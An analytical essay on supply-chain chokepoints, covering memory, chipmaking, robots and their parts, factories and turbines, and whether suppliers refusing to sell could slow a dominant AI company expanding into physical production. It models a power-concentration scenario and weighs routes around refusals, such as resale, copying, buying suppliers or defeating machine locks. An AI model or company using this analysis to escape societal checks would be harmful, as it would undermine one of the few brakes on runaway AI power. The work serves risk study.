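In the third quarter of 2026, the industry's DRAM revenue was almost five times what it had been a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew by only 4 percent, according to TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* (2026). The average price per bit must therefore have more than quadrupled. Total DRAM revenue for the quarter exceeded $192.6 billion (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

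AI is the main cause. HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factory space, which IDC (2025) called a "zero-sum game" because each wafer that goes to an Nvidia chip is unavailable for phones and laptops. IDC now expects phone makers to ship 14 percent fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025. Buyers of AI memory got that supply by outbidding people who wanted phones, and a dominant AI company would respond the same way if one memory maker refused to sell to it.

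Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 and to continue through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). The bank BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to come close to balance by mid-2027 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts to weather expected chip demand*, 2026).

### Half the memory already has a buyer

Large customers have responded by buying years ahead. IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the memory used for storage (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). People in the supply chain told Han (2026, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*) that the two Korean makers reserve about 70 percent of their capacity for such agreements and Micron about 60 percent. These figures may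 be higher partly because they count capacity that the makers have set aside but not yet sold.

The memory supply agreements are long and hard to leave. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has signed five-year deals with five large data centre customers and was close to agreement with five more. *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (ChannelNews, 2026) reports that some cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 or 2031. Sellers are asking for 25 to 30 percent of the cost in advance. Goldman Sachs estimates that, with 30 percent paid in advance, ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall 32 to 51 percent below its forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by cancelling (quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily).

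The contracts make a refusal to sell much more effective against a company that needs memory and has no such agreement. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which needs 15 percent of the world's HBM, has no agreement, and the sellers have committed the shares Han reports to other customers. SK Hynix then has 30 percent of its output uncommitted, which is 15 percent of the market. Samsung has about 10 percent of the market uncommitted, and Micron has about 7 percent.

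| Who refuses | Buyer's index if all output is available | Buyer's index after contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| SK Hynix | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Given the contracts, two refusals are enough. Han's figures cover all memory, and HBM supply is probably tighter, since Epoch AI described all three makers as effectively sold out in May 2026. If all supply is already committed, the company has to buy memory from another customer or pay a seller to break a contract.

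A dominant AI company would probably have a supply agreement, either directly or through its cloud provider. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which news reports put at about 40 percent of world output. A memory maker that refused to supply a customer with an agreement would have to return the customer's deposit and might owe damages, and the customer could lose years of deliveries.

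### A fourth maker

China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the closest to a new entrant. According to Counterpoint Research, its share of all DRAM revenue rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later. It fell to 9 percent in the third quarter, behind Samsung at 38, SK Hynix at 29 and Micron at 21, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share may fall further as the Korean makers ship more of the newest HBM.

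CXMT has shown that a fourth firm can become a large producer of ordinary memory with long-term state support and a large home market. But it has no visible share of HBM and cannot buy EUV machines, and an American AI company would risk trouble with its own government by depending on it. CXMT might still help such a company indirectly, because each phone that uses its memory leaves the other three producers with a little more factory space for HBM.

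### When the memory makers fixed prices

All three of today's HBM makers once belonged to the same cartel. The European Commission found that ten firms coordinated DRAM prices between July 1998 and June 2002. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and Micron took part, along with Infineon of Germany, Nanya of Taiwan, and the Japanese firms Elpida, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi. The firms dealt with each other mostly in pairs. Before negotiating with a big computer maker, managers compared the prices they meant to quote with their counterparts at other firms.

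The cartel's victims were powerful buyers, including Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Apple. Computer makers typically renegotiated memory prices every couple of weeks, so deals were frequent and fairly small, and the cartel had many chances to notice a member cheating. It still could not keep prices up when demand collapsed in 2001, and the industry's DRAM revenue fell by more than half that year.

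The cartel ended in June 2002, when the US Department of Justice began to investigate. Micron cooperated in exchange for leniency and paid no criminal fine. Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and paid $160 million. Hynix agreed to pay $185 million and Samsung $300 million in 2005, and Elpida $84 million in 2006, for a total of $729 million. Several executives went to prison. The European Commission fined cartel members €331 million in 2010 and also spared Micron, which had told it about the cartel.

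Ten firms managed this for almost four years, so three could presumably do it more easily now. They may not even need to talk, because a few sellers who watch one another closely can keep supply short without an agreement that a court would punish. American buyers accused the same three firms of jointly holding back supply in 2016 and 2017, but the courts dismissed the case. An appeals court agreed in 2022 that each firm could have had its own reasons to limit output.

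But the cartel fixed prices, and none of its members had to turn down a large order. The closest the industry has come to a proven joint refusal is a lawsuit by Rambus, a Californian chip designer. Rambus claimed that memory makers had conspired to restrict production of memory based on its design, so that computer makers would choose a rival standard. Samsung settled in 2010, and a San Francisco jury rejected the claim against Micron and Hynix in 2011.

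Memory makers lose little by jointly refusing to supply the AI company during a shortage, and the current shortage has already made them rich. Suppose the AI company offered Micron $10 billion a year on top of the market price to sell to it anyway. Micron's DRAM revenue was $39.75 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the offer would add about 6 percent to a year of DRAM revenue at that rate. Micron's board could hardly have refused such an offer in its 2023 financial year, when Micron made a loss and $10 billion was almost two thirds of its entire revenue.

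The AI company could also offer to pay for a memory maker's new production lines. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered this to SK Hynix, and have even offered to pay for the EUV machines to go in them. This is harder to refuse than a higher price, because it would give one maker a lasting advantage over the other two. A single order this large also makes a cartel of three difficult to sustain.

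The DRAM cases are good evidence that three memory makers could take a large share of an AI company's gains by charging high prices, and in 2026 the makers seem to be doing so without any known agreement. The cases are much weaker evidence that these firms would refuse to sell. If they did refuse together, their best target would be a customer without a long-term contract.

### Film and glass cloth

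The substrate under each accelerator consists of many thin layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. Nearly all makers of advanced substrates use film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. The substrate's stiff core contains glass cloth, which in large packages must expand very little when heated, or the board will warp and break its connections to the chip. Nitto Boseki, another Japanese company, makes most of the preferred cloth, which it calls T-glass.

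Market share is usually estimated at more than 95 percent for Ajinomoto's film and around 90 percent for T-glass. These estimates come largely from the companies and the trade press, and no official statistics exist to check them. The evidence that these materials are scarce is somewhat better. DIGITIMES lists T-glass, other low-expansion glass cloth and high-end substrates made with Ajinomoto's film among the likely bottlenecks of 2027. UDN's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成* (2026) reports that TrendForce also counts substrates, CoWoS and HBM among the parts in short supply.

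Other firms make films and cloths similar to the scarce ones, but packaging companies are slow to trust a substitute. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so they test a new material for many months to reduce the risk of warped boards. A determined AI company could get through those tests sooner by accepting more failures.

However, neither supplier could do much to one particular AI company. Ajinomoto sells film to substrate makers, who sell boards to packaging firms, who work for chip designers, and the AI company is further down the chain. The film also costs very little compared with the chip and ships in rolls, so any substrate maker could pass some on. Ajinomoto could probably stop a large part of the world's accelerator production, but it has no practical way to stop only one AI company's share.

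### Where a refusal would work best

The table ranks these steps by how much a refusal could harm one dominant AI company that does not buy Chinese chips. The replacement times are rough estimates that assume the company has made no preparations.

| Rank | Step | Who would have to refuse | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 6 to 18 months |
| 2 | Advanced packaging | TSMC | 6 to 12 months |
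| 3 | HBM | Two or three makers | Several years for a new maker |
| 4 | Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google and several others | 1 to 3 years for a new design |
| 5 | Film and glass cloth | One firm for each | A year or more |
| 6 | Design software | Three vendors | Probably months |

HBM would take longest to replace, but it ranks below TSMC's two services because at least two firms would have to act together to withhold it. Film and glass cloth each have a more dominant supplier than HBM does, but those suppliers cannot cut off just one customer. Accelerator design ranks fourth because the company could respond by designing its own chip, though it would then need manufacturing capacity from TSMC again.

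TSMC can withhold chips on its own when an AI company has its own design, because it knows whose chip it is making even if Broadcom places the order. Withholding chips is harder when the AI company rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, since those chips are the same whoever uses them. TSMC would then need Nvidia and the cloud companies to enforce the refusal, and some of them might prefer to keep the customer.

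Samsung would gain the most if TSMC refused to make the AI company's chips. It would have a rich, desperate customer whose very capable engineers could help improve its yields, and it could put its own HBM in the package. The refusal could hold for well over a year if Samsung joined it. Otherwise, TSMC might delay the AI company only by the months needed to move its design to Samsung, and would have helped its largest rival catch up.

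## Robots and their parts

A dominant AI company would have more engineering skill than it could use but very little manual labor. In September 2025 Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that such a company would start with people. It could pay millions of them to work in special economic zones, where AI would watch through their phones and tell unskilled workers where each part goes. It would also build robots for mining, driving, construction and factory work, and use them to build more factories and robots.

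Robots are unusual among the inputs because robots that can build robots would eventually let the company make its own memory, machines and everything else. Their makers would be selling it the means to do without suppliers. A memory maker that sells to the company also helps it grow, but the company will need more memory next year. Kokotajlo expected AI to learn to operate robots very quickly and thought that producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck.

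### Industrial arms

Most factory robots are arms fixed in one place that weld, lift or assemble. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects 655,000 in 2026. China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total, or 59 percent. The United States came second with about 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,200.

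Many firms make these arms. The latest shares by firm are for 2023, when ABB and Epson had 13 percent each, Fanuc 11, Kawasaki and Yaskawa 8 each, KUKA 6, and Denso and Universal Robots 4 each, according to the chart site Voronoi. That gives:

13² + 13² + 11² + 8² + 8² + 6² + 4² + 4² = 655

If none of the other makers had more than 4 percent of the market, the full score was at most about 785. Both figures are far below the American threshold of 1,800 and are what a market of 13 to 15 equal-sized firms would score. The market may have become less concentrated since then. EVSINT's *Top 10 Industrial Robot Manufacturers by Market Share 2026* quotes an estimate that the top ten makers' combined share fell from 64.6 percent in 2023 to 62.3 percent in 2024.

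A score by country is partly guesswork. Japanese factories made 207,004 robots in 2025, according to *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* from JARA, the Japanese industry association, which may define robots more broadly than the federation does. Chinese makers sold 195,000 in their home market. Those are roughly 34 and 32 percent of the world's installations, so the score is at least 34² + 32², or about 2,200. It would be about 3,300 if one other country made all the rest. Two governments would have to act together to block most of the supply, which is hard to imagine given relations between China and Japan.

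### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are a much smaller and younger business. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reported the federation's first count, of about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use. Broader counts, which include small robots for research and entertainment, are closer to 13,000. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and a further 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

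All the leading makers are Chinese. The table gives their shares in percent.

| Period in 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTECH | Galbot | Next maker | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 43.1 | 31 | 4.4 | 5 | 2.9 (Leju) | 2,871 |
| Third quarter | 28.8 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 (Booster) | 1,956 |

Within months, the market's concentration fell from the equivalent of 3.5 equal-sized firms to the equivalent of 5.1. UBTECH shipped roughly 970 robots in the first six months of the year and about 3,200 in the next three. A maker that can grow that quickly can also replace much of what a rival refuses to sell, so these market shares are poor evidence of any maker's power over a buyer.

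The score by country is much higher, though estimates differ. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global for the 97 percent share, which covers the first half of 2026 and gives a score of about 9,400 (97²). TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will account for nearly 70 percent of production in the whole year, which would make the score about 4,900 or somewhat more. American makers have a small share on either estimate. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

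### What robots could do in factories in late 2026

Industrial arms work fast and precisely, but mostly repeat the same task in a place engineers have prepared for them. Humanoids are supposed to handle the jobs between those tasks, but so far they do little of that work. Most of their current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely, according to the federation's September release, *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026). Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in each plant. Many of the robots sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to collect AI training data.

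The most advanced deployments are in Chinese electronics and car-parts plants. AgiBot's G-series robots load and unload machines and work at assembly stations there, and Galbot has tested a heavier model on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. UBTECH expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026. Manufacturing accounted for about 2,900 humanoid shipments (13 percent) in the first half of the year, and warehousing for about 1,100 (5 percent). Factories install about a hundred times as many industrial robots as humanoids. In December, Counterpoint Research's Ethan Qi said the factory and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70 percent of shipments, but that category presumably includes guides and receptionists, which Counterpoint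 Research counts separately.

Better AI would not fix everything that holds these robots back, because their hardware also fails. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats durability as the first bottleneck to using robot hands outside the laboratory. According to the survey, Figure AI reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part in its pilot at a BMW plant.

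Refusing to sell humanoids to an AI company in late 2026 would therefore hold back some of its research but have little effect on its production. This could change abruptly if the company's AI learned to do skilled work with existing hardware, and humanoid makers might notice only when the orders arrived. The same software could make the 5 million installed industrial robots more useful, and the company wouldn't need to buy those robots because it could sell the software to their owners.

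### Inside a humanoid

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, reports that the parts for one humanoid cost between about $30,000 and $150,000. Unitree, however, sells its small G1 for about $13,500. Actuators, which move the joints, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20 percent, computing for 10 to 15, and batteries and structural parts for 5 to 10 each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands.

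Each actuator contains an electric motor. Electric cars, factories and household products use the same types of motor in huge numbers, so McKinsey considers the risk of a shortage low. The strongest motors contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China has about 90 percent of the capacity to make these magnets. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* gives Japan and the United States 3 percent each, so the score by country is at least 90² + 3² + 3², or 8,118.

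A motor spins too fast and too weakly to move an arm directly, so most joints need a speed reducer. The usual type in humanoids is the harmonic drive, in which a thin, flexible toothed cup turns inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and with far more force. The teeth have to be extremely accurate, and the cup has to flex millions of times without cracking. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has about half the market and Chinese firms have about 42 percent, according to Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publication. Those shares give a concentration score of at least 2,500 by firm and about 4,260 by country.

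Some joints push in a straight line instead. They use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers travel along a screw and carry a heavy load in a small space. McKinsey considers these screws more likely to run short than harmonic drives, because only a few firms make them, such as Sweden's SKF, and delivery takes a long time. According to *Industry Chain Topic*, an unsigned industry summary, two Swiss firms that belong to the same group, GSA and Rollvis, have a near-monopoly on the best roller screws. That would make roller screws the most concentrated part in the robot, but the evidence is weak. Humanoid.guide's figure of 47 percent for all Western makers of precision screws suggests a more open market.

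Sensors range from ordinary cameras to devices that detect force. Few firms make the six-axis sensors that measure pushes and twists at a robot's wrist or ankle. McKinsey names ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot among them, and explains that makers must calibrate these sensors very carefully, with little automation. Many start-ups make touch sensors for fingertips, but no design has become standard. Battery cells come from large firms including CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI.

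The onboard computer is usually a module from Nvidia's Jetson series. Tesla uses its own computer, adapted from the one in its cars, and Qualcomm has launched a processor for humanoids. An AI company could also run most of a robot's computation in a data centre and leave only fast control tasks, such as balance, to simpler chips in the robot.

The table ranks the parts roughly by how much trouble a refusal to supply them could cause. The replacement times are estimates, guided by McKinsey's risk grades and Humanoid.guide's finding that a new supplier of actuator parts takes 6 to 36 months to earn its first revenue.

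| Part | Who makes it | Lowest possible HHI | Time to find or build a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | Mostly Chinese firms | 8,118 by country | Years outside China |
| Roller screws | A few, mainly European | Unknown | 1 to 3 years |
| Harmonic drives | Harmonic Drive Systems, China's Leaderdrive, a few others | 2,500 by firm, 4,260 by country | 1 to 3 years |
| Six-axis force sensors | A few specialists | Unknown | 1 to 2 years |
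| Onboard AI computer | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Tesla for itself | Unknown | About a year to redesign |
| Joint position sensors | Several | 2,725 by country | Months |
| Precision bearings | Many | 2,625 by country | Months |
| Motor control boards | Many | 1,525 by country | Months |
| Motors, battery cells | Many | Unknown | Months |

*Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) grades the parts differently. It counts motors, wiring and batteries among the true chokepoints, and reports that nobody currently winds motors for humanoids in the United States. Both assessments can be right, because McKinsey considers whether the world makes enough motors and this paper considers whether America could make its own. An AI company that doesn't need American-made motors can buy them from Japan.

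### Parts nearer to chokepoints than the robots

Industrial arms are the clearest case of a product whose market is less concentrated than the market for one of its parts. Their heavily loaded joints use a sturdier gear called an RV reducer, and Japan's Nabtesco has 65 percent of that market, according to Humanoid.guide. Nabtesco's share alone gives a concentration score of 65², or 4,225, more than six times the minimum score for the arms. If Nabtesco stopped production, most of the big arm makers would soon run short of gears.

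But Nabtesco sells to arm makers, not AI companies, so like ASML it would have difficulty singling out one AI company. It is also less powerful than its market share suggests. If an AI company built its own arms and needed 15 percent of the world's RV reducers, it could still turn to the other makers, which supply 35 percent, if Nabtesco refused to sell to it. Its buyer's index would then be 35 ÷ 15, or 2.3, as long as it could outbid those makers' other customers. There would be many of them, because robots of all kinds accounted for only 35 percent of revenue from precision gears in 2025, according to Design Solutions' *Market revenues for precision gears grew 7.8% in 2025* (2026).

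Harmonic drives look even easier to replace. According to ameliakmichael's *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*, the robot maker Universal Robots bought about 13 percent of its precision reducers from Leaderdrive in 2018 and about 31 percent in 2019. Harmonic Drive Systems runs its plants at only half capacity, according to the same list, so it has a strong reason to accept any large order.

Even if everyone is willing to sell, the parts at the top of the table are likely to slow the company down because they are hard to make in large numbers. Another Chinese maker, Han's Motion, produced a little over 80,000 harmonic drives in 2023, according to The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics. That is enough for about 4,000 humanoids with 20 such joints each. A million humanoids would need 20 million drives, and McKinsey notes that the factories need special tooling, precise measuring equipment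 and a long period of testing before customers trust the product.

### Could the makers turn one buyer away?

Kokotajlo's claim holds up best for industrial arms. If a company needed 15 percent of the world's output, about 98,000 arms in 2026, all eight makers listed above could refuse to sell to it and its index would still be 33 ÷ 15, or 2.2. The company would still get enough arms, though it might have to accept less precise ones and redo some programming.

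For humanoids, a company that needed 15 percent of the third quarter's shipments could lose AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH and still have an index of 25 ÷ 15, or 1.7. The index would fall to 1 only if all five leading makers refused to sell. Five firms can form a cartel, but China has more than 140 makers of humanoids, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times, and most of them would welcome such an order. The leaders are also small enough that a large order could tempt them. Going by their results for the first part of 2026, AgiBot and Unitree together take in just under $1 billion a year, about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August.

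However, 15 percent of a quarter's humanoids is only about 2,400 robots, and a company pursuing the physical expansion Davidson describes would want far more. Counterpoint Research expects makers to ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, supplying a million would take about twenty years. The company's index would be 0.05 if every maker cooperated, and any maker that refused would slow the company in proportion to its share of shipments.

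How much that matters depends on growth. If the company can use robots to build more robots, a smaller starting stock costs it a fixed delay:

Delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of robots still available)

If AgiBot refused to sell, the company could still buy 71 percent of the world's humanoids. It would need about half a doubling to make up the shortfall (log₂(1 ÷ 0.71) ≈ 0.5), which would take two weeks under Davidson's assumption of monthly doubling. If AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH all refused, the delay would be two months. The formula assumes that robots can build more robots and that nothing else runs short first, neither of which is true today. Until they can, a refusal would delay the company for as long as it takes to set up new production.

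### Resale, copying and making its own

A company that robot makers refused to supply could get robots through other buyers. China exported robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Bethel and colleagues report that 74 percent of Unitree's humanoid sales go to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Stopping thousands of such customers from reselling would be very hard. A maker might be able to disable a resold robot through its software, because modern humanoids connect to networks, but a company with very good AI would probably replace the software.

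Buying one robot and copying it is possible but of limited use, because taking apart a harmonic drive shows the shape of its teeth but not how to cut and harden thousands of cups that all last for years. Bethel and colleagues describe an American example of this gap between design and production. The US Army's research laboratory funded work on four-legged robots that a foreign firm turned into a cheap product, while the resulting American robot sells for about sixty times the price. Still, Chinese firms are reverse-engineering Western roller screws, so copying can work with several years of sustained effort.

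Better software might also reduce the need for precise parts. Bethel and colleagues note that nobody has systematically measured how much looseness in the gears or unevenness in the motors a robot's control software can tolerate. Some specifications may reflect only one supplier's habits. Small robots that work beside people are on average 2.6 times less precise than traditional industrial arms, and AI can compensate for some of the difference. A company with much better control software than anyone else might build useful robots from gears that today's makers would reject, which would greatly increase the number of possible suppliers. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect the robot's chokepoints to weaken as AI improves. Unlike reinventing a lithography machine, this work can start with experiments on robots that anyone can buy.

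Designing its own robot would not be a large step for such a company, since most humanoid makers already do this. McKinsey finds that no firm sells a standard actuator for humanoids the way some firms sell engines to carmakers, so robot companies design or heavily modify their own. The American firms 1X and Figure AI have brought motors and other critical parts in-house to depend less on China, according to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*. One large car-parts supplier went from having no humanoid business to being a leader in actuators in under two years. The AI company might get there faster by buying one of these firms or converting a car plant. This is quick compared with the years ASML needed for a new machine, but still longer than a six-month lead.

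### What the Chinese government could withhold

The case against Kokotajlo depends on geography, because one government could order nearly all humanoid makers to refuse to supply an AI company. Suppose China stopped exports of humanoids to a company that needed 15 percent of world output. By Smart Analytics Global's figures, makers elsewhere would have 3 percent, so the company's index would drop from 6.7 to 0.2. Non-Chinese makers shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of 2026. By the delay formula, a company left with 3 percent of the world's humanoids would fall about five doublings behind, which is five months at one doubling a month. An order from Beijing could therefore use up most of a six-month lead, while AgiBot's refusal would use up two weeks.

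The same order would affect industrial arms much less. Japan produced more than twice as many in 2025 as a buyer with 15 percent of the market would need, and European makers would add to that supply. An AI company could start its expansion with arms on fixed mounts or wheels and human workers for tasks the arms can't do, as Kokotajlo suggested, and add humanoids later.

The Chinese government could affect more robots by withholding parts than by withholding finished robots, because a Japanese arm or an American humanoid may still contain Chinese magnets. Tom's Hardware quotes an estimate from the consultancy Bain that Chinese firms account for at least 55 percent of the cost of some core humanoid components. It also reports that Elon Musk complained in April 2025 that a Chinese block on magnet exports had affected production of Optimus. Tesla had to ask for a licence. That put pressure on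 one identifiable buyer during a trade dispute, which is closer to withholding inputs from one dominant AI company than anything a robot maker has done.

If China withheld robots or their parts, other governments could retaliate against its own industry. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) found that Chinese robot companies depend on Nvidia's software and chips for physical AI and on some foreign machine tools. Robots and magnets that China sold to third countries could still reach the AI company.

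The United States has meanwhile restricted its own supply of robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new foreign-produced humanoids and four-legged robots for sale in the country, citing national security, according to its fact sheet, FCC (2026). Models it had already authorised are unaffected, and makers can apply for exceptions. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) explains that "foreign-produced" follows the rules for government purchases, which set a minimum for domestic content. If an American AI company assembled a new humanoid at home from mostly Chinese parts, its own government might therefore treat the robot as foreign. The company could avoid the rule by putting its robot factories in another country, if that country's government allowed them.

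## Factories, machine tools and power equipment

A dominant AI company that couldn't buy enough robots could design its own and look for a factory to build them. China produces roughly 28 percent of the world's manufacturing output by value, the United States 17 percent, Japan and Germany 5 or 6 percent each, and India and South Korea about 3 percent each. The concentration score by country is therefore around 1,150, well under the American threshold of 1,800. The score by firm is far lower. The United States has about 240,000 manufacturing firms, and the European Union has about two million. Almost certainly, no firm has more than 2 percent of world output, and if so, the score by firm cannot exceed 200.

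Factories specialise, so each manufacturing job the company needs is better treated as a separate market. These jobs include casting metal, moulding plastic, assembling circuit boards and putting the finished product together. For most of them, there are hundreds or thousands of capable factories.

### Factories for hire

Many of these factories belong to contract manufacturers, which build other firms' designs for a fee. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, is the largest, with sales of more than $200 billion a year. Jabil, an American rival, agreed in 2025 to build humanoid robots for the start-up Apptronik. In Austria, Magna Steyr has built cars for Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Toyota, and in 2025 it began assembling them for the Chinese maker Xpeng. Such firms make their money by serving customers who compete with each other, so they have little reason to turn one away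 unless other customers pressure them to, which might happen. Foxconn, for example, builds servers for several companies that a dominant AI company would be beating, and they could threaten to take their orders elsewhere.

A refused buyer can usually find another factory, but it loses time. The new factory has to order moulds and fixtures, which often takes two to four months, then make trial batches, train its workers and correct unforeseen faults in the drawings. The whole process might take weeks for a simple bracket and, at a fair guess, six months to a year for a robot.

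Reaching acceptable quality can take longer. Apple began assembling iPhones in India in 2017, with willing suppliers and plenty of money, and India made about a fifth of all iPhones in the year to March 2025. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that only about half the casings from one Indian factory were good enough to use. Apple was not in a hurry for most of that time, though, and a company whose AI could coach every worker would presumably learn faster.

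### Machine tools and servers

Any factory that makes metal parts needs machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders. China makes about a third of them by value, Germany and Japan somewhat more than a tenth each, and Italy and the United States a little less. Hundreds of firms make ordinary machines, but far fewer, mostly Japanese, German and Swiss, make machines that cut complicated shapes to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The market for the electronic controls that steer the cutting tools is even more concentrated. Japan's Fanuc has about half of it worldwide by most estimates, which gives a concentration score of at least 2,500.

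During the Cold War, the Western allies and Japan agreed not to sell the best machine tools to the Soviet Union. But between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine used false export papers to ship the Soviets large milling machines for cutting submarine propellers. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the machines' controls. These two suppliers were enough to defeat the agreement. Partly to prevent such leakage, several Japanese makers now fit their best machines with a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it, and only the maker can unlock it. That would make second-hand machines much less useful to a buyer the makers had refused to supply, at least until the buyer's engineers defeated the lock.

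AI server assemblers are easier to replace, although the business looks concentrated. Foxconn said in 2025 that it had about 40 percent of the market, and Quanta and Wistron, also Taiwanese, have much of the rest. If Foxconn refused to supply a company that needed 15 percent of the world's AI servers, the other assemblers' 60 percent share would give that company a buyer's index of 4 (60 ÷ 15). Assemblers can also add production lines within months. But they need accelerators, so the firms that allocate those chips have more leverage over the buyer.

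### Turbines and transformers

Large gas turbines have far fewer makers. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries took 90 percent of heavy-duty orders over a decade, according to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). Even if they had shared those orders equally, the score would be at least 2,700 (3 × 30²).

All three have years of orders to fill. GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts (GW) at the end of the third quarter of 2026 (Boursorama, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). It planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in that quarter (GE Vernova, 2026), and at that rate the 122 GW would take about six years to produce. In December the company was selling production slots for 2030 to 2032, and it expected to be sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova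 Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026).

Gas turbine makers cannot expand quickly because they also depend on specialised suppliers. POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* identifies rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest part of the turbine as the main bottlenecks. Only a few firms make large forgings, and many of them already supply several turbine makers. Some turbines have left the factory without rotors or blades, which workers installed later on site.

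High-voltage transformers, which connect power plants and data centres to the grid, have more makers. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Hyosung, HD Hyundai Electric and several Chinese firms build large ones. Buyers still waited an average of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent, but only by 2030.

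Some high-voltage components have fewer sources. Most of the world's high-voltage direct current lines use parts from Trench, a German firm that GE Vernova is buying for $9 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. Trench has nearly $5 billion of orders, or about three and a half years of work at its annual revenue of $1.4 billion. The purchase also shows that a rich company can respond to a scarcity of suppliers by buying one, although GE Vernova does not expect to complete the deal until the second half of 2027.

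The table compares these products. The waits are for a new customer that nobody has refused.

| Product | Main makers | Lowest possible HHI | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Three | 2,700 | 3 to more than 5 years |
| Large transformers | A dozen or more | Unknown, probably low | 2 to 3 years |
| Machine tool controls | Fanuc, Siemens, Mitsubishi Electric | 2,500 | Months |
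| High-precision machine tools | Dozens | Unknown | Several months to a year |
| AI server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 1,600 | Months, if chips are available |

### A full order book is not a refusal

Suppose an AI company wants 5 GW of large turbines a year. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, puts the world market at 100 to 120 GW (Steitz, 2026, *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises*), so the company wants roughly 5 percent of it. If the three leading makers all refused and the others could supply 10 percent of the market, the company's index would be 10 ÷ 5, or 2. But if every maker has already sold everything it will build before 2030, the index for delivery before then is zero, even if they would all want the order.

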